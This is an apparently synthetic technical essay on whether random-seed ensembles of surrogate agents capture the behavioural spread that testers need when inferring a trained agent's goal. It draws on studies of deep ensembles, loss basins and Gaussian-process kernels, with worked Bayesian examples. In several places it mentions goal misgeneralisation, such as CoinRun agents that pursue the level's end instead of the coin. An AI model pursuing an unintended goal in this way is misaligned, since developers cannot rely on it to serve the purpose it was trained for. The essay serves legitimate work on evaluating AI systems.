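# Whether random-seed ensembles capture the behavioural spread from architecture, hyperparameters and curriculum

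## Why a predicted behaviour needs a spread

Goal recognition is the task of working out an agent's goal from its behaviour. The agent may be a person, a robot or a computer program, and the observer usually starts with a short list of possible goals. One use is to study AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Developers know which reward they gave out, but the trained system may pursue something else that happened to earn the same reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. To find out which goal a system has learned, a tester can watch it in new situations and compare its behaviour with that of systems whose goals are known.

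The trained system is the agent under test, and each goal on the list is a candidate goal. The tester learns how an agent with a given candidate goal would behave by training one, called a surrogate.

### Surrogates and Bayes' rule

Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022) used an early form of this method in *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a separate learner for each candidate goal, giving it 100 points for reaching that goal and nothing otherwise. Each learner built a Q-function, an estimate of how much future reward each action would bring in each state. Given a record of an unknown actor's moves, their program picked the goal whose Q-function was closest to the record. It recognised goals accurately even when training stopped before it converged, so the learners did not have to be good at their tasks.

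A smallest distance gives an answer but no degree of confidence. Bayes' rule supplies one. For two candidate goals A and B it reads:

odds of B against A after the test = odds before the test × P(behaviour | B) / P(behaviour | A)

Here P(behaviour | A) is the probability that an agent pursuing A would do what the agent under test did. If the behaviour is five times as probable under B as under A, observing it multiplies the odds of B over A by five. A single surrogate isn't enough to estimate these probabilities, because it shows only one way an agent with goal A can behave. The tester also needs to know how much the behaviour of other agents with the same goal differs from the surrogate's.

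One option is to write the probabilities down as a formula. *Agents and Devices* (2018) includes an agent that takes an optimal action with probability 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate. Another option is to average over a collection of agents. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot that has to guess which meal a person is cooking. Each meal has a "policy bank", which is a set of policies that each give the probability of every action in every state. The bank for an omelette might hold several orders of adding the ingredients. The robot calculates how probable an action is for a given meal by taking the unweighted average over that meal's bank, and it updates its belief by Bayes' rule after every action.

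Averaging over agents at each action suits an agent that may switch methods halfway, but it suits a trained network less well. Suppose half of all agents with goal A always turn left and the other half always turn right. The probability of ten left turns in a row under A is then one half, but averaging at every turn would multiply one half by itself ten times and give about one in a thousand. A tester should therefore score each agent once, over the whole test, and examine how the scores vary between agents.

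### One reward, many policies

Agents with the same goal behave differently partly because several policies are often equally good under the same reward. Theorists tend to avoid this problem by making a simplifying assumption. For example, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) assumes that an optimal agent takes all its optimal actions with equal probability, but acknowledges that a real observer would more likely see just one of the optimal policies.

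Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, measured how much harm this can do. They set up a small grid with two goals, each with several shortest routes, and generated agents that always took one particular shortest route to each goal. The recogniser had one Q-function per goal, and its training had favoured a different, equally short route to one of the goals. After the first 20 to 40 per cent of a path, its F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1) was between 0.3 and 0.5, which is about chance. Recognisers that had learned to imitate earlier paths by the same agents scored 1. But this approach needs recordings of the agent pursuing goals that the observer already knows, and there are none for an agent whose goals are unknown.

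Training may also fail to separate the candidate goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the "training-compatible goal set" as all the reward functions under which the agent's action is the best one in every state it visited in training. Their example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin always sits at the end of the level, so the set contains both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separates the two with test levels that put the coin elsewhere, and some agents miss it and run on to the end. The ambiguity can also be partial. In a gridworld from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents earn reward for apples and can pick up shields against monsters. The rewards held enough information to tell the intended goal from the wrong one, yet an agent with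 the wrong goal would still have done well in training.

This is also a problem for the surrogates. As long as the coin is always at the end, a reward for reaching the coin is the same as a reward for reaching the end, so surrogates trained on the two "different" goals would be the same agents. The tester has to make the two rewards differ, for instance by scattering the coins, and the surrogates then no longer share the training history of the agent under test.

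Even knowing an AI system's goal for certain would not be enough to predict its behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a system that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly what each does to the patients in its training environment. It then meets patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models of the disease that agree on every observation from training but disagree about which treatment is better for the new patients. An observer who knows the system's goal and knows that it is competent therefore cannot rule out either choice. The example comes from a theory of perfectly optimal agents, so real agents, which also make mistakes, should be harder to predict.

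### Recipes, seeds and training paths

The recipe is everything a developer chooses before training starts. It includes the architecture (the layout of the network), the learning algorithm and its hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each learning step), the data, and the curriculum (which tasks the learner trains on, and in what order). The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the network's initial weights and the order in which training levels come up. An agent's training path is its recipe together with the particular run that produced it.

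A seed ensemble is a set of models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. Behavioural spread is how much a set of agents differ in what they do in a given test situation. Seed variance is the variance among runs of one recipe, and recipe variance is the variance among the averages of different recipes. The total variance for an agent drawn at random from a range of recipes is the average seed variance plus the recipe variance.

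Seeds alone can have large effects. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a new seed was enough to switch a maze agent's preference from colour to shape. But a seed ensemble holds architecture, hyperparameters and curriculum fixed, and the tester may know nothing about those used for the agent under test.

Testers vary only the seed because that takes less compute and engineering work than varying the whole training recipe. Even one policy per goal can take a lot of compute. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) infer a designer's true reward from the stand-in rewards the designer picks, and the exact calculation needs a policy for every reward the designer could pick. They reduce the computation by sampling a small pool of rewards and computing the behaviour for each in advance. Training two candidate goals with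 ten seeds each takes 20 runs. Repeating this for ten recipes takes 200, and someone has to design each recipe and get it to work.

### One score, two verdicts

Suppose every test level has one object on the left and one on the right, and the tester measures the share of levels on which an agent takes the left one. There are enough levels that counting noise is negligible. Surrogates average 0.70 under goal A and 0.50 under goal B. Before the test, the tester thinks the two goals are equally likely. The agent under test then scores 0.55.

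The tester trains a seed ensemble for each goal and finds a standard deviation of 0.05 in both. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the natural logarithm of the odds on B is

[(0.55 − 0.70)² − (0.55 − 0.50)²] / 2σ² = 0.01 / σ²

With σ = 0.05 this comes to 4, so the odds favour B by about 55 to 1. The score is three standard deviations from A's average and only one from B's, so the evidence for B looks conclusive.

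Suppose the averages of different recipes also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The variances add, so the total variance is 0.05² + 0.12² = 0.0169, and the standard deviation becomes 0.13. The logarithm drops to 0.59 and the odds to about 1.8 to 1.

| Spread that the tester allows for | Standard deviation | Distance from A's average | Distance from B's average | Odds on B | Probability of B |
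|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 0.05 | 3.0 standard deviations | 1.0 | 55 to 1 | 98% |
| Seed and recipe | 0.13 | 1.2 standard deviations | 0.4 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |

The agent, its score and the two averages are the same in both rows. The tester would not have discovered the problem by running more seeds. A thousand runs instead of ten would give a more precise estimate of the 0.05 figure, but the odds would stay near 55 to 1. Even the calculation in the second row is generous, because it relies on 0.70 and 0.50 being the right averages for the whole range of recipes, and surrogates from a single recipe cannot establish that.

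A wrong spread can reverse a verdict as well as overstate the evidence for it, because the two goals may have different spreads. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.13 among agents with goal A and 0.05 among agents with goal B, and the agent under test scores 0.30. That score is nearer to B's average than to A's, but it is four standard deviations from B's and about three from A's, and the odds favour A by about 10 to 1. If the tester had used 0.05 for both goals, the same score would have overwhelmingly favoured B.

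Underestimating the spread can also lead the tester to run the wrong tests. Ghose and colleagues steer people towards "critical decision points", states in which the average policies for different goals disagree most. Mindermann and colleagues use a stricter criterion to choose their questions, the total uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the true reward were known. For surrogates, this means a level is informative when agents with different goals behave differently on it and agents with the same goal behave alike. In the worked example, the gap between the averages is 0.20, which is four standard deviations by the seed spread but about one and a half by the total spread, so a tester who looks only at seeds would rate this test much too highly.

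### Which agents stand for a goal

All of this depends on which population of agents represents "an agent with goal A". Earlier studies have mostly defined that population by building it themselves.

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) trained a neural network, the ToMnet, to predict how agents would behave in simple gridworlds from a small sample of their past behaviour. The experiment with learned agents used 120 of them, one for each combination of three "species", four preferred objects and ten seeds. One species was blind but had a memory, one saw a small window around itself and had no memory, and the third had both sight and memory. The ToMnet was then tested on 120 new agents with the same species and preferences but ten new seeds. The experiment therefore tested whether its predictions generalised to new seeds, but not to new species or preferences.

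Two other results in the paper are relevant to the gap. In a simpler experiment with agents that moved at random, some species more predictably than others, a ToMnet trained on one species predicted new members of that species better than members of another. Training on a mixture of two species helped because the network learned to account for both kinds. Rabinowitz and colleagues also learned from the ToMnet that, among the agents with sight but no memory, some followed walls by the left-hand rule and the others by the right-hand rule. A tester with only two or three such agents as surrogates could easily have missed one of the groups.

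A recent successor, *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026), controls its population even more tightly. It simulates pedestrians who walk to one of 24 places, with preferences and beliefs that the simulator sets. Doering, Malladi and colleagues note that any finite stretch of behaviour fits many combinations of mental states. Their model can learn to tell these combinations apart because the simulator supplies the right answers in training and every pedestrian takes a nearly shortest path.

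Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, drop the assumption that agents behave sensibly. They train a network on examples of behaviour, each paired with the reward behind it, to infer the reward from the behaviour. With simulated robot arms, they used 1,280 tasks and 100 demonstrations of each. In one experiment, the arm only gestured towards where an object should go and never picked anything up. Policies trained on the inferred rewards covered about 82 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for policies trained on the true rewards.

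They also prove that, as the data grow, the method approaches the best inference that the behaviour allows. The proof assumes that behaviour at deployment comes from the same distribution as behaviour in training. Some such assumption is hard to avoid. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that an observer cannot in general infer both an agent's reward and how it turns reward into behaviour, because many combinations of the two explain the same actions.

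For surrogates, the condition is that the agent under test behaves like a new draw from the population the tester trained. If the agent was trained with the tester's own recipe and an unknown seed, a large enough seed ensemble meets this condition. If it was trained with someone else's architecture, settings and curriculum, the ensemble covers only part of the variation, and in the worked example the missing part was larger.

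## What changes when only the random seed changes

Most of the evidence on how seeds affect behaviour comes from image classifiers and language models, because researchers can train them in large numbers and test them on the same inputs. A classifier's label for a picture corresponds to an agent's action in a situation.

### Measuring how far two models differ

Comparing accuracies is not enough, because two models can be right equally often and still be wrong about different things. Suppose two models sort the same ten pictures into cats, dogs and birds, with mistakes in bold:

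| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | cat | dog | bird | cat | dog | bird | cat | dog | bird | cat |
| Model 1 | cat | dog | **dog** | cat | dog | **cat** | cat | dog | **cat** | cat |
| Model 2 | cat | dog | bird | cat | dog | **dog** | cat | **cat** | bird | **dog** |

The two models each label seven of the ten pictures correctly, but they give different labels to pictures 3, 6, 8, 9 and 10. Their disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which two models' answers differ, is therefore 0.5.

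Models that make more mistakes have more room to disagree. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, adjusted for this by dividing the disagreement rate by the error rate, which gives 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.7, in the example. Zero would mean that the models always answer alike. They also calculated how often two models would disagree if the mistakes of one had nothing to do with the mistakes of the other. With accuracies a and b and C possible labels, the rate is

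a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) + (1 − a)(1 − b)(C − 2)/(C − 1)

The terms a(1 − b) and b(1 − a) give the share of inputs that only one model gets wrong, and the last term gives the share that both get wrong with different answers. For the ten pictures, the formula gives 0.42 + 0.045 = 0.465, so these two models disagree about as much as unrelated models would.

Error inconsistency is the share of inputs that exactly one of the two models gets wrong. It leaves out picture 6, where both are wrong, and comes to 0.4. Unrelated mistakes would give 0.42. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) builds the correction for chance into the measure by using a statistic called Cohen's kappa. It starts from the share of inputs on which the models are both right or both wrong:

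κ = (observed share − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

Here kappa is (0.60 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.05. A kappa of 1 would mean the models err on exactly the same pictures.

These measures use only a model's final answer and ignore its confidence. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities p and q that two models assign to each possible answer y:

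KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂[p(y) / q(y)]

If one agent goes left with probability 0.51 and another with probability 0.49, their most likely actions differ, yet the divergence is only about 0.001 bits. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.99, the most likely action is the same but the divergence is about 2.3 bits. For a larger set of models, researchers often use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each model's probabilities lie from the average of the set.

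Dividing by the error rate makes sense when there is a right answer. A test that separates two candidate goals often has no right answer. For example, running past the coin to the end of the level succeeds under one goal and fails under the other. The plain disagreement rate and the divergence are therefore more useful for surrogates.

An average over pairs can also hide how disagreement is distributed among the models. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, warns that similarity between pairs does not imply similarity across a group. Among ten models, an average disagreement of 20 per cent could mean that every pair differs on a fifth of the inputs, or that nine models are identical and the tenth differs from them on every input.

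### Why distance between weights misleads

Comparing the networks' weights directly doesn't reliably show whether they behave differently. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's output. Even a layer of ten units can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so two networks can be far apart in weights and behave identically.

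Weights can also keep moving after behaviour has settled. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) found that late in the training of the Pythia family of open language models, the squared distance between the weights and their earlier values grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The divergence between the outputs grew only as about the 0.2 power of the number of steps, so ten times as many steps would multiply the squared weight distance by ten and the output divergence by about 1.6. Kishino and colleagues suggest that this gap arises because a network's units can be reordered in many ways without changing its outputs, though they call their analysis of the causes preliminary.

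Researchers therefore compare models in function space, meaning by their outputs. The layout of weight space still helps explain where differences between seeds come from.

### Basins and the paths between them

Every setting of a network's weights has a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training data. Training moves the weights towards lower loss and ends in a basin, a roughly bowl-shaped region of low loss.

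A researcher can check whether two trained networks lie in the same basin by mixing their weights in varying proportions and measuring the error of each mixture. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) defines the error barrier as the highest error among these mixtures minus the average error of the two original networks. The networks have linear mode connectivity when the barrier is close to zero, which Frankle and colleagues defined as below 2 percentage points.

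Networks from different seeds usually fail this test. In 2018, however, two groups led by Felix Draxler and Timur Garipov found curved paths of low loss between such networks. Fort and colleagues built one of these paths and found that accuracy stayed fairly constant along it while the predictions changed. Networks with equal loss can therefore behave differently, even when a low-loss path connects them.

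Frankle and colleagues also asked when a run commits to a basin. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order and different random alterations to the images. When they copied the network before any training, the barrier was high for everything except LeNet, a tiny network for recognising handwritten digits. Halfway between the two copies, the error of the larger networks rose to the level of random guessing. But the barrier disappeared if they made the copies a little later:

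| Network and data | Point after which copies stayed in one basin |
|---|---|
| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | 1.5% of training |
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 on ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 20% |

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet has about a million photographs in a thousand classes. Copies that branched later also had less training left, which could have explained the result. Frankle and colleagues therefore gave copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks a full course of training from the branching point, and the barriers were the same. *Model Merging* (2026) still describes networks as committing early to one linearly connected region. Surrogates that branch from a shared checkpoint after this point will therefore tend to vary less than surrogates trained separately from the start.

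More recently, *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) measured how small a change can separate two training runs. Kwok and colleagues removed all randomness from training, so that two identical networks would stay identical, and then changed one copy slightly. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to send a ResNet-20 to a different basin. The same small changes had much less effect only 0.5 per cent of the way through training. Wider, shallower networks and a slower rise in the learning rate made runs more stable, but no combination they tried removed the instability at the start.

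The separated networks don't appear to be the same network with its units reordered. When Kwok and colleagues rearranged the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible, the barriers didn't shrink. A better matching method might have lowered them, but the networks' internal representations also differed. Kwok and colleagues found that weight distance had little or no relation to barrier height in fine-tuned language models, which is another reason to distrust it.

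Networks in different basins don't necessarily behave differently, though. In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks with ensembles kept inside one basin by branching from a partly trained network. On CIFAR-100, averaging predictions gave 78.2 per cent accuracy for the ordinary ensemble and 75.9 per cent for the single-basin ensemble. On CIFAR-10, the difference was only about a quarter of a point. They then trained networks within one basin to imitate the members of an ordinary ensemble, which recovered much of the lost accuracy. One basin can evidently hold quite varied behaviours, even if normal training rarely finds them. A tester who wants to know the behavioural spread therefore has to measure outputs rather than count basins.

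### Independent runs against samples near one solution

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of networks trained from different random initialisations. In the best-known study of how seeds affect behaviour, Fort and colleagues tried to explain why deep ensembles worked better than many Bayesian methods with a firmer theoretical basis. They suspected that those Bayesian methods explored only the area around one solution, whereas independent training runs reached different ones.

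"Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective" trained three networks on CIFAR-10: a small convolutional network (64 per cent accuracy), a medium one (71 per cent) and a ResNet20v1 (90 per cent). It also trained the ResNet20v1 on CIFAR-100 and a larger ResNet50v2 on ImageNet. Snapshots from a single run had similar weights and made similar predictions. Final networks from different initialisations had almost perpendicular weight vectors, and their predictions disagreed far more.

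Fort and colleagues then generated new networks around a finished one in four ways:

- Random subspace sampling moves the weights by various distances in a random direction.
- Dropout sampling switches off a random share of the network's units.
- Diagonal Gaussian sampling finds the average and standard deviation of each weight over recent training steps, and draws every weight separately from the matching normal distribution.
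- Low-rank Gaussian sampling draws new weights along the few directions in which the weights moved most during those steps.

They plotted each sample's accuracy against its disagreement with the original network, with the disagreement divided by the error rate. Samples near one solution became more diverse mainly by becoming less accurate. Independent runs were both diverse and accurate, and their advantage was larger on harder tasks and with more powerful networks.

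The differences were also large on unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues showed networks trained on CIFAR-10 a set of photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence among networks from each source:

| Source of the networks | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.384 |
| Random subspace sampling | 0.155 |
| One training run | 0.153 |
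| Low-rank Gaussian sampling | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian sampling | 0.034 |

Even a sampling method designed to visit several solutions within one run, cyclical stochastic gradient MCMC, produced less variety than independent runs.

These results are a good reason to train several surrogates instead of adding noise to one. But they do not show that a seed ensemble covers most of the ways a model could behave, because Fort and colleagues compared independent runs only with networks near a single solution. They found the same pattern with several recipes, but did not measure how much a small convolutional network disagrees with a ResNet, or two copies of one architecture disagree after training with different hyperparameters. Independent runs could be two and a half times as diverse as the best sampling method and still be much less diverse than models from different recipes.

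### Initial weights and data order

Fort and colleagues varied the initial weights and the order of the training data separately and found that both produced diversity, with the initial weights having the larger effect. Data order had more influence at higher learning rates. Other researchers at the time reached conflicting conclusions about which mattered more.

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) used separate seeds for the initial weights, the data order and the random alterations to the images. After a single pass through CIFAR-10, varying one seed gave 25 to 40 per cent less variance in accuracy than varying all three. After 64 passes, the difference had almost disappeared. Across 4,000 runs, the standard deviation was 0.158 percentage points when varying only the initial weights and 0.160 when varying all three.

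Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, saw a similar pattern in language models with 300 million parameters. They trained five models for each condition and measured the loss on text that the models had not seen:

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 0.0082 |
| Initial weights only | 0.0076 |
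| Data order only | 0.0072 |

If the two sources contributed independently, their variances would add, and the standard deviation with both would be about 0.0105. Five runs give a standard deviation only to within about a third, so these figures alone are not enough to answer the question, but they are consistent with Jordan's much larger sample. Kim and colleagues also found that varying either source gave most of the benefit of averaging an ensemble's predictions.

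The effects of the sources of randomness are not additive because training amplifies any small difference. Jordan multiplied one weight by 1.001 at the start and kept the rest of the run identical. After 128 passes through the data, the altered and original networks gave different predictions on 5.14 per cent of test images, compared with 5.19 per cent for two networks with entirely different seeds. Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen had reported the same effect in 2021 after changing a single bit.

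A tester therefore gains little by randomising more things within a recipe, at least when training is long. Altering one weight already produces nearly all the disagreement that new seeds can produce, and getting more requires changing the recipe. The recipe includes the typical size of the initial weights, and Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, found that the effect of this size depends on the rest of the recipe. Changing it moved a ResNet-9's test accuracy by 26.5 points under plain gradient descent with a low learning rate, and by 4.3 points under the Adam optimiser.

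### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Changing the seed has surprisingly little effect on a model's overall performance. Jordan trained a ResNet-9 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with the same recipe. The networks averaged 94.42 per cent accuracy on the test set, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best was 1.4 points better than the worst. Rival methods in the field often differ by less than a point, so a lucky seed can look valuable.

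To test whether some seeds were really better than others, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. The best network on the first half did no better than average on the second. The good seeds happened to suit the images in one half, and their advantage did not carry over to new images of the same kind.

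Jordan traced this to the way runs make mistakes. Each image has its own error rate ε, the share of runs that misclassify it. Whether a run gets one image wrong has almost no bearing on whether it gets another wrong. For instance, 36.2 per cent of networks were right about one image and 60.7 per cent about a second. If these outcomes were independent, 21.97 per cent would be right about both, and the actual figure was 21.83. For n independent images, the variance of a network's score across runs would be

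(1/n²) Σ ε(1 − ε)

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, almost all of the 0.149 that Jordan observed. Subtracting the predicted variance from the observed variance and multiplying the result by n/(n − 1) estimates how much the networks' accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of similar images. That standard deviation is 0.033 points. It was 0.52 after only four passes through the data, so different seeds give nearly equal accuracy only when training is long enough.

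The same calculation works for any score that averages over cases, including the share of levels on which an agent goes left. If surrogates choose left or right with even odds, independently on each of 100 levels, chance alone will give their scores a standard deviation of 0.05, which is as large as the entire seed spread in the earlier example of one score with two verdicts. If the agent under test faces the same 100 levels, its score contains this noise too, and the tester should keep it in the spread. Adding levels would shrink this noise but not the differences in the agents' overall tendency to go left.

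Jordan also found conditions in which seeds do change overall performance. He trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and estimated the same standard deviation for several sets of test images:

| Test images | Standard deviation across seeds, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, a new collection of similar photographs | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
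| ImageNet-R | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

The last three sets were designed to differ from the training images, and the sketches raised the standard deviation more than sevenfold. Fine-tuning can also be unstable. When Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger.

Tests of an agent's goal deliberately put it in unfamiliar situations, as with the maze agents whose preference for colour or shape changed with the seed. The spread across seeds on ordinary training levels is therefore likely to underestimate the spread on the test levels, so testers have to run the surrogates on the same test levels as the agent.

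### Seeds in language models

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared Pythia language models trained with different seeds, using five seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At many points in training, they gave the models the same text and calculated the KL divergence between their predictions for the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

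For the first 16 or so steps, the models all gave nearly equal probability to every token. They then converged quickly until about step 256, because they were all learning how common each word is. Next they started using the surrounding text, each in its own way, and moved apart until about step 2,000. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest finished about as far apart as they had begun. Every model kept getting better at predicting text throughout, so falling loss does not show that seeds are converging.

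The spread also depended on which words the models were predicting. The models came to agree closely on common words and on grammatical words such as "the", but they disagreed more on rare words at the end of training than at the start. An average over ordinary text would obscure this because most of the words in such text are common.

Kishino and colleagues measured such differences on a common scale, as the divergence between models in bits per byte over 10,000 texts. Pythia models with 410 million parameters and different seeds were about 0.1 bits per byte apart. Models of different sizes, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, were between 0.15 and 1.7 apart. Size is part of the recipe, and in this family even the closest pair of sizes differed more than two models with different seeds typically did. The seed figure may be somewhat low because they left out two of the nine available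 seeds after finding sudden jumps in their training loss.

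## What all members of a seed ensemble have in common

All members of a seed ensemble share a recipe, which determines what behaviours a new seed can produce and how probable each one is. For extremely wide networks, theorists can calculate the recipe's influence exactly.

### The distribution that seeds sample from

An untrained network with random weights is a random function. Each output is a sum of small contributions, one from every unit in the last hidden layer. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent contributions follows a normal distribution, and with enough units the outputs for any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. Its kernel K(x, x′) gives the covariance between the outputs for two inputs. When the covariance is high, a network that gives a large output for x will probably give a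 large output for x′ too.

Radford Neal derived this result in 1994 for networks with one hidden layer. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended it to deeper networks and calculated the kernel layer by layer:

K₀(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x · x′) / d

K_l(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(z(x)) φ(z(x′))]

Here d is the number of input values, φ is each unit's activation function, and σ_w and σ_b set the scale of the initial weights and biases. The expectation E is over functions z drawn from the previous layer's Gaussian process. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) proved in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* that deep networks converge to a Gaussian process under broad conditions.

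Depth, activation function and initial scale are part of the recipe. They define a distribution over functions, and the seed only selects one function from it. A deeper network or a larger initial scale would define a different distribution. The theory is an approximation for real networks because their width is finite. In tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues found that the accuracy of trained networks approached that of the matching Gaussian process as the networks became wider.

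### One observation under two kernels

A small example shows how much the kernel can matter. Suppose that before training the function has mean 0 and variance 1 everywhere, and that its kernel is the squared exponential

k = exp(−r² / 2ℓ²)

where r is the distance between two inputs. The length scale ℓ controls how quickly the function varies, and here it stands for any recipe choice that makes a network's behaviour smoother or rougher. The training data consist of a single observation without noise, y = 1, at a distance of 2 from the test point. Bayes' rule then gives a normal distribution for the output at the test point, with mean ky and variance 1 − k².

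| Recipe | k | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length scale 1 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.98 |
| Length scale 5 | 0.923 | 0.923 | 0.15 |
| Either one, with equal probability | – | 0.529 | 0.72 |

The variance of 0.72 in the last row is the sum of the average seed variance, 0.565, and the recipe variance, 0.155. The recipe variance is the squared distance of each kernel's mean from the overall mean, ((0.923 − 0.135) / 2)². All seeds with the same kernel share one mean, so adding more of them would not reveal the recipe variance.

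Choosing the wrong recipe can make the spread too narrow or too wide. A tester who uses the smoother recipe, with length scale 5, gets a 95 per cent interval from 0.17 to 1.68, but 57 per cent of agents from the rougher recipe would fall outside it. A tester who uses the rougher recipe gets an interval from −1.81 to 2.08. This interval would contain more than 99 per cent of agents from the smoother recipe, but it would be too wide to distinguish many candidate goals.

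Training performance would not reveal the mistake, because under both recipes every function passes exactly through the observation. The gap between the two means grows with distance from the training data, peaks at about 2.6, and then shrinks as both means return to 0. The means agree at long distances because this example gives both recipes the same mean and variance before training, which real recipes need not have.

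### When trained ensembles match a Bayesian posterior

The example treated trained networks as draws from a Bayesian posterior, the distribution that Bayes' rule gives from a prior and data. Ordinary training doesn't usually produce such draws, even in the limit of infinite width. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) explain why in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*.

Their explanation involves another kernel, the neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′), which measures how strongly a training step on input x′ changes the output for input x. In an infinitely wide network, Θ stays constant throughout training and depends only on the architecture and the initial scale. If X and Y are the training inputs and targets and f₀ is the untrained function, training on squared error produces

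f(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y + [f₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ f₀(X)]

The first term doesn't contain f₀, so it is identical for every seed. All variation between seeds comes from the bracket, which is the untrained function minus the part of it that training removes.

With only one observation, the formula is simple enough to compare with Bayes' rule. Let κ be the covariance between the untrained outputs at the observed point and the test point, with both variances equal to 1. Let θ be the change in the output at the test point when training raises the output at the observed point by 1. The variance across seeds is then

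1 − 2θκ + θ² = (1 − κ²) + (θ − κ)²

The Bayesian posterior with kernel K has variance 1 − κ², so the ensemble's variance matches it only if θ equals κ. More generally, trained ensembles match a posterior when K and Θ are multiples of each other. In ordinary training they are not multiples, because weights in every layer contribute to Θ, while K equals the final layer's contribution alone.

*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) had already reported that gradient descent yields draws from a Gaussian process but not from the posterior of any probabilistic model. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, restate this for deep ensembles. Two changes to training restore the match:

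| How a very wide network trains on squared error | Distribution across seeds |
|---|---|
| All layers, in the ordinary way | Gaussian process that is not a posterior |
| Final layer only | Posterior with prior kernel K |
| All layers, plus a fixed random function | Posterior with prior kernel Θ |

Training only the final layer leaves the earlier layers in their random initial state. *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this method also needs infinite width for an exact match. The method in the last row, from He and colleagues, adds a random function to each network. This function stays fixed during training and supplies the variance that the untrained network lacks.

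They proved that this modified ensemble has at least as much variance as an ordinary one. In one experiment, they trained ensembles on handwritten digits and tested them on a mixture of digits and NotMNIST, a set of images without digits. Among predictions with at least 60 per cent confidence, the modified ensembles' error rate was more than 15 per cent lower than that of ordinary ensembles. The modified ensembles were slightly less accurate on digits alone, and a similar test with CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers showed no clear difference.

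*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) takes a more relaxed view and treats the ensemble of trained networks as a "generalized posterior distribution". Whether the ensemble is Bayesian matters less to a tester than in most uses of ensembles, because a posterior expresses uncertainty about the true function and the tester wants to predict another trained agent. A seed ensemble trained with the agent's own recipe is right for this purpose even if it isn't a posterior. Even an exact posterior would be wrong if it were based on a different recipe's kernel.

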